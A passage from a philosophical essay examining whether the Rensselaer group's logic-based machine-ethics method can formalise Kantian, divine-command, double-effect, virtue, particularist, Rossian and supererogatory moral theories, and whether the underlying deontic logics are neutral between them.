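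A natural fix would be to require only that the circumstances C do not guarantee the act or the goal, so that C holds without them in at least one world. The argument about false promises would still work, but the change would require rerunning the proofs and the consistency check.

Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, drawn from the philosophical literature. They check, for example, whether obligations apply to everyone alike, whether they never contradict each other, and whether the system can prohibit acts such as false promising and murder. The base logic alone passes none of the tests, a formalization that the philosopher Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passes two, and Singh's passes all eight. This score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Singh checked the system against the tests while building it. Also, no test checks whether the system can permit a harmless maxim,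 so a system that prohibited every well-formed maxim could pass the two tests about prohibiting acts.

Even with a sound definition, somebody must still turn each proposed action into a maxim, and the verdict can depend on the wording. Singh gives the example of a liar who writes his own name into the maxim, so that it covers only lies told for easy money by people called John Doe. Few people have that name, so universal adoption would do little harm and the maxim passes. The axioms contain no account of moral relevance that would exclude the name. The test can also forbid innocent acts for the same reason. Singh discusses a man whose maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics worry that this maxim fails, because sexual reproduction would stop if every man adopted it. Kantians reply that the true circumstance is that he loves a man, and the maxim then passes.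 Singh leaves the translation from situations to maxims to future work, so for now a person has to do it.

### Divine command: a rule and a list of commands

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*, in all versions of the theory, morality ultimately depends on God. The right action is the one God commands, but the content of the commands varies with the religion and the theorist.

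Bringsjord and his colleague Joshua Taylor applied the theory to robots in "The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics", a chapter in the 2012 collection *Robot Ethics*. They consider a military robot that can kill and that reasons from some knowledge of the world and what its programmers take to be divine commands. The logic reportedly follows Chisholm, whose puzzle about Jones caused trouble for SDL, and Philip Quinn, a philosopher who defended divine-command theory.

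Chisholm's work on moral requirement starts from the relation "p requires q" instead of a plain "ought". Further facts can override a requirement. For example, promising to meet a friend requires you to go, but the friend's cancelling overrides that requirement. A divine-command theorist can use this relation to say that God's command requires the commanded act, and then ask whether anything could override that requirement.

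Bringsjord's preference for divine-command ethics may help explain the choice of theory. Divine-command ethics is also a useful case for a group that claims to favour no theory, since few engineers would think of it first. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* lists it among the "more exotic" theories that machine-ethics researchers have explored.

To see what the theory needs, we can write a simple version in DCEC. The calculus has an operator for communication, S, but this is not enough for commands. If God communicates to a robot that it ought to rest today, a rule of the calculus lets us infer that the robot believes that God believes this. Nothing follows about whether the robot ought to rest. We therefore need a new symbol for commanding and an axiom that gives it moral force:

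Commands(g, a, t, σ, α) → O(a, t, σ, happens(action(a, α), t))

Here g stands for God, and the formula means that if God commands agent *a* to do α, then *a* ought to do α. A second axiom of the same form covers commands to refrain.

These axioms are conditionals, so they give a robot nothing to do until someone adds a list of God's commands. Two robots with the same axioms can therefore act differently if their lists differ. Suppose two congregations each own a delivery robot and accept both axioms, but one lists a command not to work on Saturdays and the other lists a command not to work on Sundays. On Saturday, the first robot's software proves that the robot ought to refrain from delivering parcels, and the second robot's software finds no such proof.

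The second robot still can't set off on Saturday under the method's original rule, which requires a proof that delivering is permissible. To make that proof possible, the robot's owners would have to add that obligations come *only* from commands, and that their list contains every relevant command. A believer might accept the first, since it is part of the theory, but hesitate over the second.

The prover treats g like any other name. If we replaced it throughout with a name for the hospital board, every proof would still be valid, and the robot would follow a code based on the board's commands. So the axioms capture which acts are right according to the theory, given the list, but not its claim that they are right *because* God commands them. This may not matter for controlling a robot's behaviour, but a divine-command theorist would say that the axioms leave out the theory's central point.

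### Double effect: a principle that needs several inputs at once

The Rensselaer group's most detailed formalization of a moral principle is of the doctrine of double effect. It combines deontological and utilitarian elements, since it requires both a ranking of actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory and a utility function. It also requires information about what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. The cars have the same options and utilities, but one has learned to like killing dogs. When both hit the dog, only the car that did not intend to kill it complies with the doctrine.

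An action α complies if it satisfies the clauses below. Γ stands for all the premises available to the robot's software, I is the operator for intention, γ is a positive threshold, and ⊬ means that no proof exists.

| Clause | Condition | Formula, slightly simplified |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden. | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | The good outweighs the harm by more than γ. | Γ ⊢ U(α) > γ |
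| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect. | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for some good f that α starts, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for some bad f that α ends |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect. | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad f that α starts, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for every good f that α ends |
| F4 | No bad effect is the means to a good one. | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad f and good g |

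The published F1 has an extra negation, which would make it pass only actions that nobody can prove permissible, but the sentence introducing it makes the intended meaning clear. The paper also describes a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action. It leaves this clause for future work because it requires reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances.

The symbol ▷ in F4 means "is a means to", which required a new test. The test deletes every formula that mentions the people and objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still comes about. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means to it; otherwise, the bad effect was only a side effect.

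### The trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley on track 1 will kill two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to track 2, where it will kill P3. In the second, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which stops the trolley but kills P3.

The utility function gives each person's death a value of -1 and everything else 0, and the authors set γ at 0.5. Either action causes one death and prevents two, so its utility is +1 for every moment up to the horizon, and both pass F2. (This counts a death that never happens as a bad fact that the action "ends", a loose use of the word that F3a needs as well.)

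The intention comes from an obligation. Γ includes a formula stating that the agent ought to save both P1 and P2, although ideally the agent would derive it from something more basic. DCEC's rule connecting obligation to intention then yields the conclusion that the agent intends that neither of them dies, which satisfies F3a. F3b also holds because there is no proof that the agent intends P3's death, and F1 holds because nothing in Γ forbids switching or pushing.

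Only F4 distinguishes the cases. If we delete every formula that mentions P3 from the switch case, switching the trolley still saves P1 and P2, so P3's death is a side effect. If we do the same in the push case, nobody is there to stop the trolley, and P1 and P2 die. P3's death is therefore a means, and the action fails F4. The software approves the switch and rejects the push, as the doctrine's defenders would expect.

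| Step | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating the trolley with no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the trolley with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | complies | does not comply |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases combined, bringing the total to a little over four seconds. This speed is encouraging, but the test used fewer than 40 formulas, and the group had expected a working robot to need four million. The two cases come from a set of 19 trolley problems that psychologists had used with human subjects, and the paper reports no results for the other 17.

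The test for means would misclassify some slightly different cases. Suppose P3 is a signalman, and the agent shouts to him to pull the lever. He does, and the trolley swings onto track 2 and kills him. His death does nothing to save P1 and P2, so a defender of double effect would probably call it a side effect. But deleting every formula about P3 also deletes the pulling of the lever, and without that P1 and P2 die. The test would therefore classify his death as a means, because it does not distinguish a rescue that depends on P3's death from one that depends only on his presence. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition is "far from perfect", and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object.

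The clauses are also more permissive than the 2006 method in one respect, because F1 requires only that there be no proof that the action is forbidden, rather than a proof that it is permissible. The robot can therefore do harmless things that its code never mentions, but it can also do harmful things if somebody forgot to write down the prohibition. F3b has the same weakness, since the less the designers have recorded about what a robot intends, the more easily it passes. In addition, no program can always confirm that a proof does not exist, because provability in first-order logic is undecidable, a point made in the paper's discussion of efficiency.

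They suggest that the doctrine "in a sense rises above" debates about which ethical theory is best. Part of their evidence is a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which a large number of participants made choices that fitted the doctrine, whatever their ethical persuasion. This shows that the doctrine describes a common pattern of judgement, which might be a good reason to build it into robots that have to work with people. It does not place the doctrine above the theories, because an act utilitarian would reject F4 outright and see no reason to treat the push differently from the switch.

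### What a swap changes

Each code needs a different kind of input, so the work of switching depends on which codes the overseers switch between.

| Code | What expresses the principle | What else somebody must supply | How the same principle can give a new verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | a rule for comparing totals | options, effects, a utility table, a horizon | count two hours instead of three |
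| List of prohibitions | the list itself | facts for recognising each forbidden act | none, unless the facts change |
| Kant's test | a procedure for judging maxims | a maxim for each action, facts about universal adoption | describe the action differently |
| Divine command | a rule giving commands moral force | a list of commands | move the day of rest |
| Double effect | clauses F1 to F4 | prohibitions, utilities, a horizon, a threshold, intentions | raise the threshold |

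The 2006 method's distinction between the ethical code Φ_C and the domain facts Φ_D does not separate these inputs cleanly. It is a domain fact that drilling makes a noise, but valuing an hour of noise at -2 and a working lift at 5 is a moral judgement, even though the values look like data and an engineer might well store them with the floor plan. Similarly, a believer may regard "God commands rest on Saturday" as a plain fact, but in the robot's software it determines what is obligatory. If overseers replace only the formulas that look ethical, they may leave part of the old ethical code in place.

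The owners of the block of flats could also make the reverse mistake by replacing the utilitarian axioms with the one that gives divine commands their moral force and changing nothing else. The robot's software would still contain the table of utilities, but no axiom would use it. With no commands written down, the robot could not derive an obligation involving the lift or the path. It would stay at the desk, unable to prove that staying there is permitted.

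## Which moral views resist being written as axioms?

The utilitarian, deontological and divine-command codes each begin with a principle that fits in one sentence. The Rensselaer group's later claim to cover "any ethical theory" is plausible only if every moral view has principles of this kind. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that if people cannot formulate an ethical code for a robot, "our logic-based approach is impotent". They strongly recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

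They call the area beyond this limit "amoral territory", which suggests that there is no morality where nobody can state a principle. Some moral philosophers would disagree, because they think people can act rightly or wrongly in situations that no principle covers.

### Virtue ethics: learning from people we admire

In a common version of virtue ethics, the right action is the one a virtuous person would perform. This gives a programmer little to write down, and some philosophers doubt that anything more exact is available. John McDowell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), holds that a person knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person".

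Govindarajulu and colleagues anticipated this objection when they first formalised virtue ethics in 2018. They replied that somebody has to start formalising parts of virtue ethics if it is to compete with its rivals in machine ethics. They chose the "exemplarist" theory of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Zagzebski thinks we learn moral terms by pointing to exemplars such as saints and heroes, much as we can learn the word "water" by having someone point at some, without knowing any chemistry. We identify exemplars by admiring them, and then study them to find out their traits.

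A fuller version came from Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*. It has four steps:

1. **Admiration.** A learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased by it and believes that its total utility is greater than zero. "Pleased" is a basic term with no definition.
2. **Exemplar.** An agent whom the learner admires at least n times is an exemplar for that learner.
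3. **Trait.** An agent has the trait ⟨σ, α⟩ if it performs actions of type α in at least m situations, and σ is a generalization of those situations.
4. **Learning.** If the learner believes that an exemplar has the trait ⟨σ, α⟩, it acquires the trait. From then on, it does α whenever σ holds.

The generalization in step 3 can use anti-unification, which puts a variable wherever two formulas differ. From "talking with Jack calls for honesty" and "talking with Jill calls for honesty", the learner gets "talking with anyone calls for honesty". The group preferred this to deep learning because people often learn virtues from one or a few examples.

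The formalization was tested on a simulated market. An agent, d, observes a seller accurately describe one new item and one old item when asked. The input already states that d considers the seller an exemplar, so the simulation does not test how admiration produces an exemplar. The prover then derives a trait for d, and when someone asks d about another item, d describes it accurately. The prover took 3.6 seconds.

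The trait is supposed to be a form of honesty, but it applies only when d believes that a statement is true *and* that making it has positive total utility. Suppose d is selling a kettle, and admitting that it is old would lower d's utility by 10 and raise the buyer's by 8. The total is -2, so the trait does not require d to admit it. Most virtue ethicists would expect an honest seller to tell the buyer anyway.

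Utility also enters earlier, in the definition of admiration, which changes the theory more deeply. For Zagzebski, we find good people through admiration and learn from them what is good. In the formalization, the learner must have a utility function before it can admire anyone. Govindarajulu and colleagues criticise the philosopher Thomas Hurka's rival formal account of virtue, partly because nobody has shown that it differs from formal accounts of consequentialism. Their own account is vulnerable to the same criticism. As in the work on double effect, the source of the utility function remains an open question.

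Step 4 causes a different problem, because the learner acquires every trait it believes an exemplar has. If a robot admires a nurse for her patience and notices that she also hums on her rounds, it will start humming. Humming would also count as a virtue if enough admired nurses did it, because a virtue is defined in English as a trait that at least n virtuous agents have, where a virtuous agent is an exemplar for at least n others. (The printed formula omits "virtuous", so any habit shared by n agents would qualify.)

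None of the four steps uses the operator for obligation. A learned trait implies that the robot *does* α, not that α is permissible, so the overseers would need another axiom to connect virtues with permissions. The formalization preserves the idea of acquiring stable habits from other people, but its habits are rules without exceptions. A robot that had learned honesty from Jack and Jill would therefore be honest even with a murderer looking for his victim.

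We could bring the formalization closer to Zagzebski's view by deleting the utility condition and having the overseers list the exemplars. The result would resemble the divine-command code, with a short rule and a list that supplies most of the moral content.

### Reasons that change direction

Moral particularists hold that good moral thinking does not depend on principles. The boldest deny that there are any defensible moral principles, while more cautious ones allow that there may be some.

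Jonathan Dancy, the view's leading defender, sets out the main argument for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no longer even a weak reason to believe it is red. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons. He thinks reasons for action work the same way, since an act's illegality usually counts against it but can count in its favour as a protest. He sees no ground for thinking that moral reasons are different.

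In *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, Tsu illustrates the moral case with a bluffing game, where the fact that a statement is a lie can become a reason to make it. Suppose a care-home robot plays such a game with a resident who wants a proper opponent. A total ban on lying would spoil the game, so the robot's code needs an exception. But if the resident is confused and thinks she is playing for her savings, bluffing is wrong again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motivation for particularism is that principles commonly have exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual.

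Holism does not by itself prevent a moral view from being written as axioms. "Do not lie, except in games whose players understand the stakes" is a general rule that makes the significance of a lie depend on context. The act-utilitarian code for the block of flats is also sensitive to context, since it required the noisy lift repair only when there was a spare part. Several generalists (defenders of moral principles) have made this reply. The Stanford entry on particularism and generalism notes that Kant arguably treated happiness this way, as counting in favour of an act only when pursuing it was consistent with the moral law.

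Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". This may be a good reason for philosophers to stop looking for principles, but an accidentally true one would still give a robot correct verdicts.

A different form of particularism is more damaging to the method. The philosopher Richard Holton describes a view on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A theorem prover needs a finite description of its axioms. If this view is correct, the designers could keep adding true axioms forever without completing the code.

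### Can the list of exceptions end?

Generalists can respond to each counterexample by adding a condition. Dancy considers the principle that a promise to do something is a reason to do it. If the promised act is immoral, generalists can limit the principle to promises to do things that aren't immoral. If someone made the promise under duress, they can exclude that case too. They hope that eventually nobody will be able to think of another counterexample.

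Dancy replies that the long version no longer describes a reason, because the reason to act is still that you promised. The absence of duress is an "enabling condition", which allows the promise to count as a reason but isn't itself a reason to keep it. The full list of conditions therefore only guarantees that it contains a reason, and Dancy asks why reasons should need such a guarantee.

This is a serious reply to a philosopher who wants principles to explain *why* acts are right. It does little against the Rensselaer method, because a theorem prover needs only a guarantee. If every promise that met the listed conditions gave the robot a reason to act, the software could use that fact even if only one of them was, strictly speaking, the reason. But the list has to end, and Dancy sees no obvious stopping point.

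Most philosophers on both sides accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So some exceptionless generalization about lying must exist. In theory, we could take every possible case in which lying is wrong, describe each one in full non-moral detail, and join the descriptions with "or". Both sides generally agree that the result would not be a moral principle, because it would be enormously long and full of irrelevant facts.

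It would not be a usable axiom either. Suppose only 22 yes-or-no features affected whether a lie was wrong. They would allow 2²² = 4,194,304 combinations. If each combination needed its own verdict, this one question would require more than the four million formulas that Bringsjord and colleagues expected for a robot's whole theory. The method works only if moral cases follow patterns that a much shorter set of formulas can capture.

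People with practical wisdom can judge a wide range of new cases correctly, and the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that this is possible only if a finite number of reasons and exceptions interact in regular ways. Critics respond that we gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances. I find the critics persuasive about the general argument, but a hospital robot does not face every possible case. A short list of exceptions might cover nearly everything that happens on one ward, whether or not morality as a whole can be codified.

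### A particularist machine?

A machine could also judge cases without anyone writing principles for it. Marcello Guarini explored this possibility at the 2005 AAAI symposium by building artificial neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical connections in response to examples, to classify moral cases. If such a network could classify new cases correctly, that success might support the particularist idea that moral judgement doesn't require principles.

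Guarini also looked at how we test and revise our classifications by comparing contrasting cases. He concluded that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate certain kinds of principles. Revision makes particularism harder to defend. If a network approves of one bluff and condemns another that seems the same, we want to know which difference between them matters, and naming that difference partly states a principle.

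Guarini later developed this thought in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. A standard is "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited, and *contributory* if it specifies what counts for or against an act without settling the overall verdict. The paper treats surveyable contributory standards as attempts to state how cases resemble one another. He has also argued for a possible middle ground between particularism and generalism.

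None of this would let a particularist use the Rensselaer method. A trained network might produce a good verdict about the card game, but it would not supply the proof the robot needs before it acts. The overseers could turn each verdict into an axiom afterwards, much as code J contained a single order to disconnect a patient, but these axioms would not help with the next case.

### Duties that need weighing

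In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a list of "prima facie" duties, which include keeping promises, showing gratitude, acting justly and not causing harm. Each duty always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but another duty can outweigh it. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what we ought to do overall. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes an injured stranger on the way has a prima facie duty to keep the promise and another to help the stranger, and must judge which matters more.

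The list of duties is easy to formalise, provided that the designers don't write each duty with the ordinary obligation operator of standard deontic logic (SDL), which would turn the conflict between the promise and the stranger into a contradiction. Weighing the duties is harder. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes two systems that do this numerically: MedEthEx, which gives advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. For each action, the systems multiply a score for how well it satisfies each duty by that duty's weight, then add the results. They select the action with the highest total.

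Suppose a patient refuses a tablet, and the robot can either accept her refusal or tell a doctor. Somebody has scored the options:

| Option | Respecting her choice | Preventing harm | Total with equal weights | Total if harm counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tell a doctor | -1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot accepts the refusal if the duties have equal weight, but tells a doctor if preventing harm counts double. Either set of weights turns Ross's list into a single principle for overall duty, "do whatever has the highest total", and he thought we should do without that kind of principle. With these weights, the robot can run on Ross's duties, but it no longer follows his account of how to apply them.

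### What defeasible rules capture

Another approach is to use defeasible rules, which hold by default but give way to exceptions. Dyoub and colleagues use answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to such rules. We can write the care-home robot's rule about lying as:

wrong(X) ← lie(X), not game(X)

Suppose a rule makes X wrong if X is a lie and none of the software's facts imply that X is part of a game. If someone then adds the fact that X is part of a game, the software withdraws its conclusion that X is wrong. Classical logic does not allow a new fact to cancel a conclusion, but the non-monotonic logics that Powers wanted for a Kantian machine do.

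Defeasible rules suit part of Ross's view and the growing list of conditions on promises. The robot can presume that there was no duress, and keep a promise on that basis, until it learns otherwise. But somebody still has to list duress as an exception. Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" really means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. The corresponding clause in the program means only that none of the *listed* exceptions applies. If nobody thought to list confused residents, the robot will take the old woman's savings without detecting anything wrong.

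Dyoub and colleagues think that experts cannot write rules for all possible situations, so they propose learning them from examples. Their example is a customer-service chatbot. A trainer labels its answers as ethical or unethical, and the software revises its rules as the cases arrive:

| Case | The answer to the customer | Trainer's label | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes a health claim with no evidence | unethical | every answer is unethical |
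| 2 | has supporting evidence | not unethical | an answer without evidence is unethical |
| 3 | exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | no change |
| 4 | exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |

The software finds rules that nobody wrote, but the trainer makes the moral judgement in every row, and the designers chose in advance which features the rules can mention: lack of evidence, false belief and exploiting emotions. If an answer is wrong because it reveals another customer's address, the software cannot learn why. A particularist would expect this to keep happening, since any feature might become relevant in some circumstances. After case 4, the learned rules allow an answer to exploit a customer's emotions as long as it has evidence and spreads no false belief, although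 the paper describes manipulating customers through fear as unethical.

### Acts beyond duty

Some views have clear principles but need more categories than obligatory, permissible and forbidden. Suppose a woman donates a kidney to a stranger. Most people would say that she did something admirable that she had no duty to do. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. With k for "she donates a kidney", SDL can express that donating is neither obligatory nor forbidden:

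¬○k ∧ ¬○¬k

The same formula is true of whistling on the way to work. SDL can represent both acts as optional, but it can't represent one as much better than the other.

In 2017 Bringsjord proposed an "ethical hierarchy" for both robots and people, and argued that at least the vast majority of current deontic logics cannot express the moral distinctions it contains. The hierarchy runs from moral perfection to the diabolical. Drawing on Chisholm's work, he places two levels of supererogatory acts above duty. At the other end are "suberogatory" acts, which in Chisholm's scheme are bad to do but not forbidden, such as taking the last good seat on a train when somebody else would enjoy it more.

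He puts a rescue by an imaginary robot on the lower supererogatory level, although the same rescue by a human would be on the higher one, because the robot can process information but may have no conscious experience. So the hierarchy classifies agents as well as actions, and a designer using it would have to take a position on consciousness. He also says that the hierarchy leaves out the agent's intelligence and that a full version would need a systematic account of intrinsic value.

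Ethical theories differ on whether to use these categories, so adding them favors some theories over others. Under the act-utilitarian axioms, the woman is obligated to donate a kidney if doing so produces more utility than any alternative, so she can do nothing better than what she is obligated to do. Bringsjord expects some strict Kantians to resist the hierarchy too, because he thinks their theories focus too narrowly on obligation.

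Under the original method, a proof that a rescue is permissible gives the robot no reason to prefer the rescue to watering the plants. For the robot to distinguish between them, designers would need to add new operators and a rule for choosing among permissible acts.

### How much "any" can include

Act utilitarianism, lists of prohibitions and simple divine-command codes fit the method once somebody supplies their tables and lists. Exemplarist virtue ethics, Ross's duties and theories with supererogatory acts can fit after revision, though the first two lose part of what made them distinctive. Particularism in its strongest form doesn't fit. McDowell's account of virtue doesn't fit either, if nobody can fully capture the good person's judgement in rules.

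Particularists make declarative statements, such as "There are no true moral principles" and "you ought to let her win this hand", but they don't provide a set of general statements from which a prover could derive the verdict about the next hand. A defender of the method could reply that particularism is not an ethical theory but a denial that we need one. The group's 2023 restriction to "credible" theories, those expressed as declarative statements, allows a similar reply. If the definition of "credible" requires a set of general statements, however, it excludes particularism without showing that it is false.

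Particularist overseers could still give a robot a code. Dancy describes principles as at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need, but a robot that lacks such sensitivity may need them. The overseers could write rules for one ward, expect them to fail sometimes, and ask staff to watch for failures. The prover would work normally, even though the overseers believed the code to be false as a general account of right and wrong.

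## Is the logic underneath neutral between codes?

When overseers swap codes, they replace rules, utility tables or lists of commands, but the logic that connects these to verdicts usually stays the same. If that logic favours some moral views over others, it will do so whichever code the overseers load.

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues required any usable ethical theory to specify how a group of moral operators applies to states of affairs, actions or both. Their examples are obligatory, permissible, forbidden and supererogatory, which they call "invariants across all ethical theories".

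If this only means that a theory must sort acts under these headings, the condition is easy to meet. An act utilitarian can leave the supererogatory heading empty. But a theorem prover works only from the rules of inference that contain an operator's symbol, so for the prover, two theories share an operator only if they have the same rules for it. Moral theories differ on some of those rules.

### Dilemmas

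Axiom A3 of standard deontic logic (SDL) implies that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that this seems, in general, "intuitively self-evident". Some philosophers reject it. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a person can have two genuine obligations and be unable to meet both, even when both come from a single sensible principle. In one of her examples, identical twins are in mortal danger and a rescuer can save only one.

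Suppose the twins, Vera and Nina, stop breathing at the same moment on a ward with one robot. Its code requires it to treat every patient who stops breathing. With v for "the robot treats Vera" and n for "the robot treats Nina", the proof runs:

1. ○v (from the code)
2. ○n (from the code)
3. ○(v → ¬n) (even in an ideal world, the robot can't treat both)
4. ○¬n (from 1 and 3, by A2)
5. ¬○¬n (from 2, by A3)

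Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so every action becomes provably permissible.

Act utilitarians have no reason to object to A3, since they would treat the two rescues as tied and permit either. Kant would not object either, because he thought duties could not conflict. Marcus, however, would have to change her code, most obviously by replacing the two duties with ○(v ∨ n), a duty to treat one twin or the other. The robot would then act sensibly, but leaving the other twin would no longer breach a duty. If the code also required staff to apologise whenever the robot failed in a duty to a patient, they would not have to apologise to the family of the twin it left, though someone who believes in dilemmas would say they should.

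Deleting A3 isn't enough to allow for dilemmas. Let q be any act, such as disconnecting every patient. Because n → (¬n → q) is a tautology, SDL's remaining rules yield ○(n → (¬n → q)), and two uses of A2 then derive ○q from ○n and ○¬n. Every act becomes obligatory and, by the same reasoning, forbidden. Deleting A3 takes the robot from being able to prove every act permissible to being able to prove none permissible. A logic that allows for dilemmas therefore also has to weaken A2 or the rule that puts ○ in front of theorems.

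By 2021 the Rensselaer group wanted its reasoning software to keep reasoning despite inconsistencies when necessary. But Bringsjord and colleagues were mainly concerned with machines that receive conflicting reports from other machines, and chose not to focus on ethical dilemmas.

### Duties that follow a wrong

A3 also causes trouble when nobody faces a dilemma. Chisholm's puzzle about Jones, the surgeon, rests on four statements:

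1. ○s (Jones ought to operate)
2. ○(s → t) (it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient)
3. ¬s → ○¬t (if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient)
4. ¬s (he doesn't operate)

Lines 1 and 2 yield ○t, lines 3 and 4 yield ○¬t, and A3 rules out having both. The contradiction makes every act provably permissible, including killing the patient. Yet the story is ordinary enough that Bringsjord and colleagues were willing to bet it had happened in some hospital.

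Lines 2 and 3 put ○ in different places. Writing them in the same form removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of the four statements redundant, although in English none of them follows from the others. If line 2 becomes s → ○t, it follows from line 4 alone, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If line 3 becomes ○(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone, because s → (¬s → ¬t) is a tautology.

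The puzzle affects some codes more than others. An act-utilitarian code can avoid it by deriving duties only from the options that are still open. Once it is too late for Jones to operate, the code compares telling the patient with not telling her and gives one verdict. Codes that resemble laws are more vulnerable because they often include remedies, such as returning stolen goods or compensating a victim. Ross's list of duties also includes reparation. In SDL, a remedy can contradict the original duty once someone has broken that duty.

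DCEC, the group's later logic, attaches a condition to each obligation, so designers can record that a duty arises only after a wrong. But its rule connecting obligation to intention is another commitment. Act utilitarians can ignore the intentions this rule produces because they judge actions by results, whereas under the doctrine of double effect, an intention can change whether an action is permissible.

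### An "ought" defined by outcomes

Rather than SDL, the two hospital robots ran on Horty's logic, which Bringsjord and colleagues call a "utilitarian formulation" of deontic logic. Their 2006 paper leaves out the logic's semantics, which Horty sets out in his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001).

In Horty's semantics, every outcome possible at a given moment has a value. We can draw a table with an agent's options as rows and what other agents might do at the same time as columns. One option beats another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. If the agent has finitely many options, "the agent ought to see to it that P" is true when every unbeaten option guarantees P.

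Suppose a resident asks a care robot whether her sister has phoned. The sister hasn't, and the robot can say so or lie. A nurse may or may not visit the resident this afternoon. If the values measure the resident's comfort, they might be:

| Robot's option | A nurse visits | No nurse visits |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 6 | 2 |
| Lie | 7 | 5 |

Lying is better in both columns, so the robot ought to lie. If the 6 were an 8, neither option would be better in both columns, and the robot would have no duty either way. Many act utilitarians would still want a verdict. If they thought a visit had a 50% chance of happening, they would compare the averages, 5 for the truth and 6 for the lie, and tell the robot to lie. So a utilitarian might use a different definition from Horty's, but his does define duty by comparing outcomes.

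Suppose the overseers load a Kantian code that forbids lying. Given the values in the table, "the robot ought to see to it that it does not lie" is false, so the code can be true only if the values are different. Subtracting 10 from every outcome in which the robot lies would be enough, because lying would then score -3 and -5, and telling the truth would beat it. Under Horty's semantics, the Kantian's rule means that the outcomes are ranked so that every unbeaten option is honest. This gives the verdict the Kantian wants but gets the explanation backwards, since Kant did not think that its outcomes made lying wrong.

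The same definition affects the hospital example. The example's plus and minus signs don't specify how to measure outcomes, but the operator ⊙ already depends on a ranking of them. If we use the published signs as that ranking, keeping H1 on life support ranks above disconnecting her whatever R2 does. "R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support ends" is then false, so code J can't be in force. J needs a different ranking, on which killing H1 ranks above keeping her alive. The example stays consistent only because none of its axioms connect the signs to ⊙.

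The rules of proof in Horty's logic hold for any assignment of values, including the Kantian's, so we can't conclude that the logic makes every code utilitarian. In 2019, Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon presented a temporal version of the logic that they called neutral, because its models contain no utility function. They showed how to convert these models into utilitarian ones without changing which formulas are valid. So the proof rules don't depend on what makes an outcome good, though they assume there is always at least one unbeaten or ideal option, which rules out dilemmas just as A3 does.

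Dyoub and colleagues suspect the opposite bias, that deontic logics suit law-like ethical systems but not consequentialist ones. This is surprising, because their survey describes the Rensselaer work as an encoding of Horty's utilitarian logic. They are right about what the formulas can express. Horty's language has no symbol for the value of an outcome, such as the utility function μ, and a consequentialist would need something like it to write "saving five is better than saving one" and have the prover derive a duty. But the claim is wrong about deontic logics in general, because a logic can define "ought" in consequentialist terms. It also overstates how well these logics suit law-like codes, since SDL handles the codes' remedies badly.

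### Can a ranking reproduce every theory?

Changing the Kantian's table is an example of what philosophers call consequentializing. To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that the instruction "bring about the best outcome you can" always gives the same verdicts as the theory. James Dreier argued in the 1990s that this works for a very wide range of theories if each agent may have a separate ranking, and Douglas Portmore has defended a similar view about all plausible theories. If they are right, a logic based on rankings could reproduce the verdicts of every plausible code, though it might not capture the reasons behind them.

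Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that there are limits. He defined consequentialism as maximising a single kind of good and broke the definition down into three conditions, each of which some theories violate:

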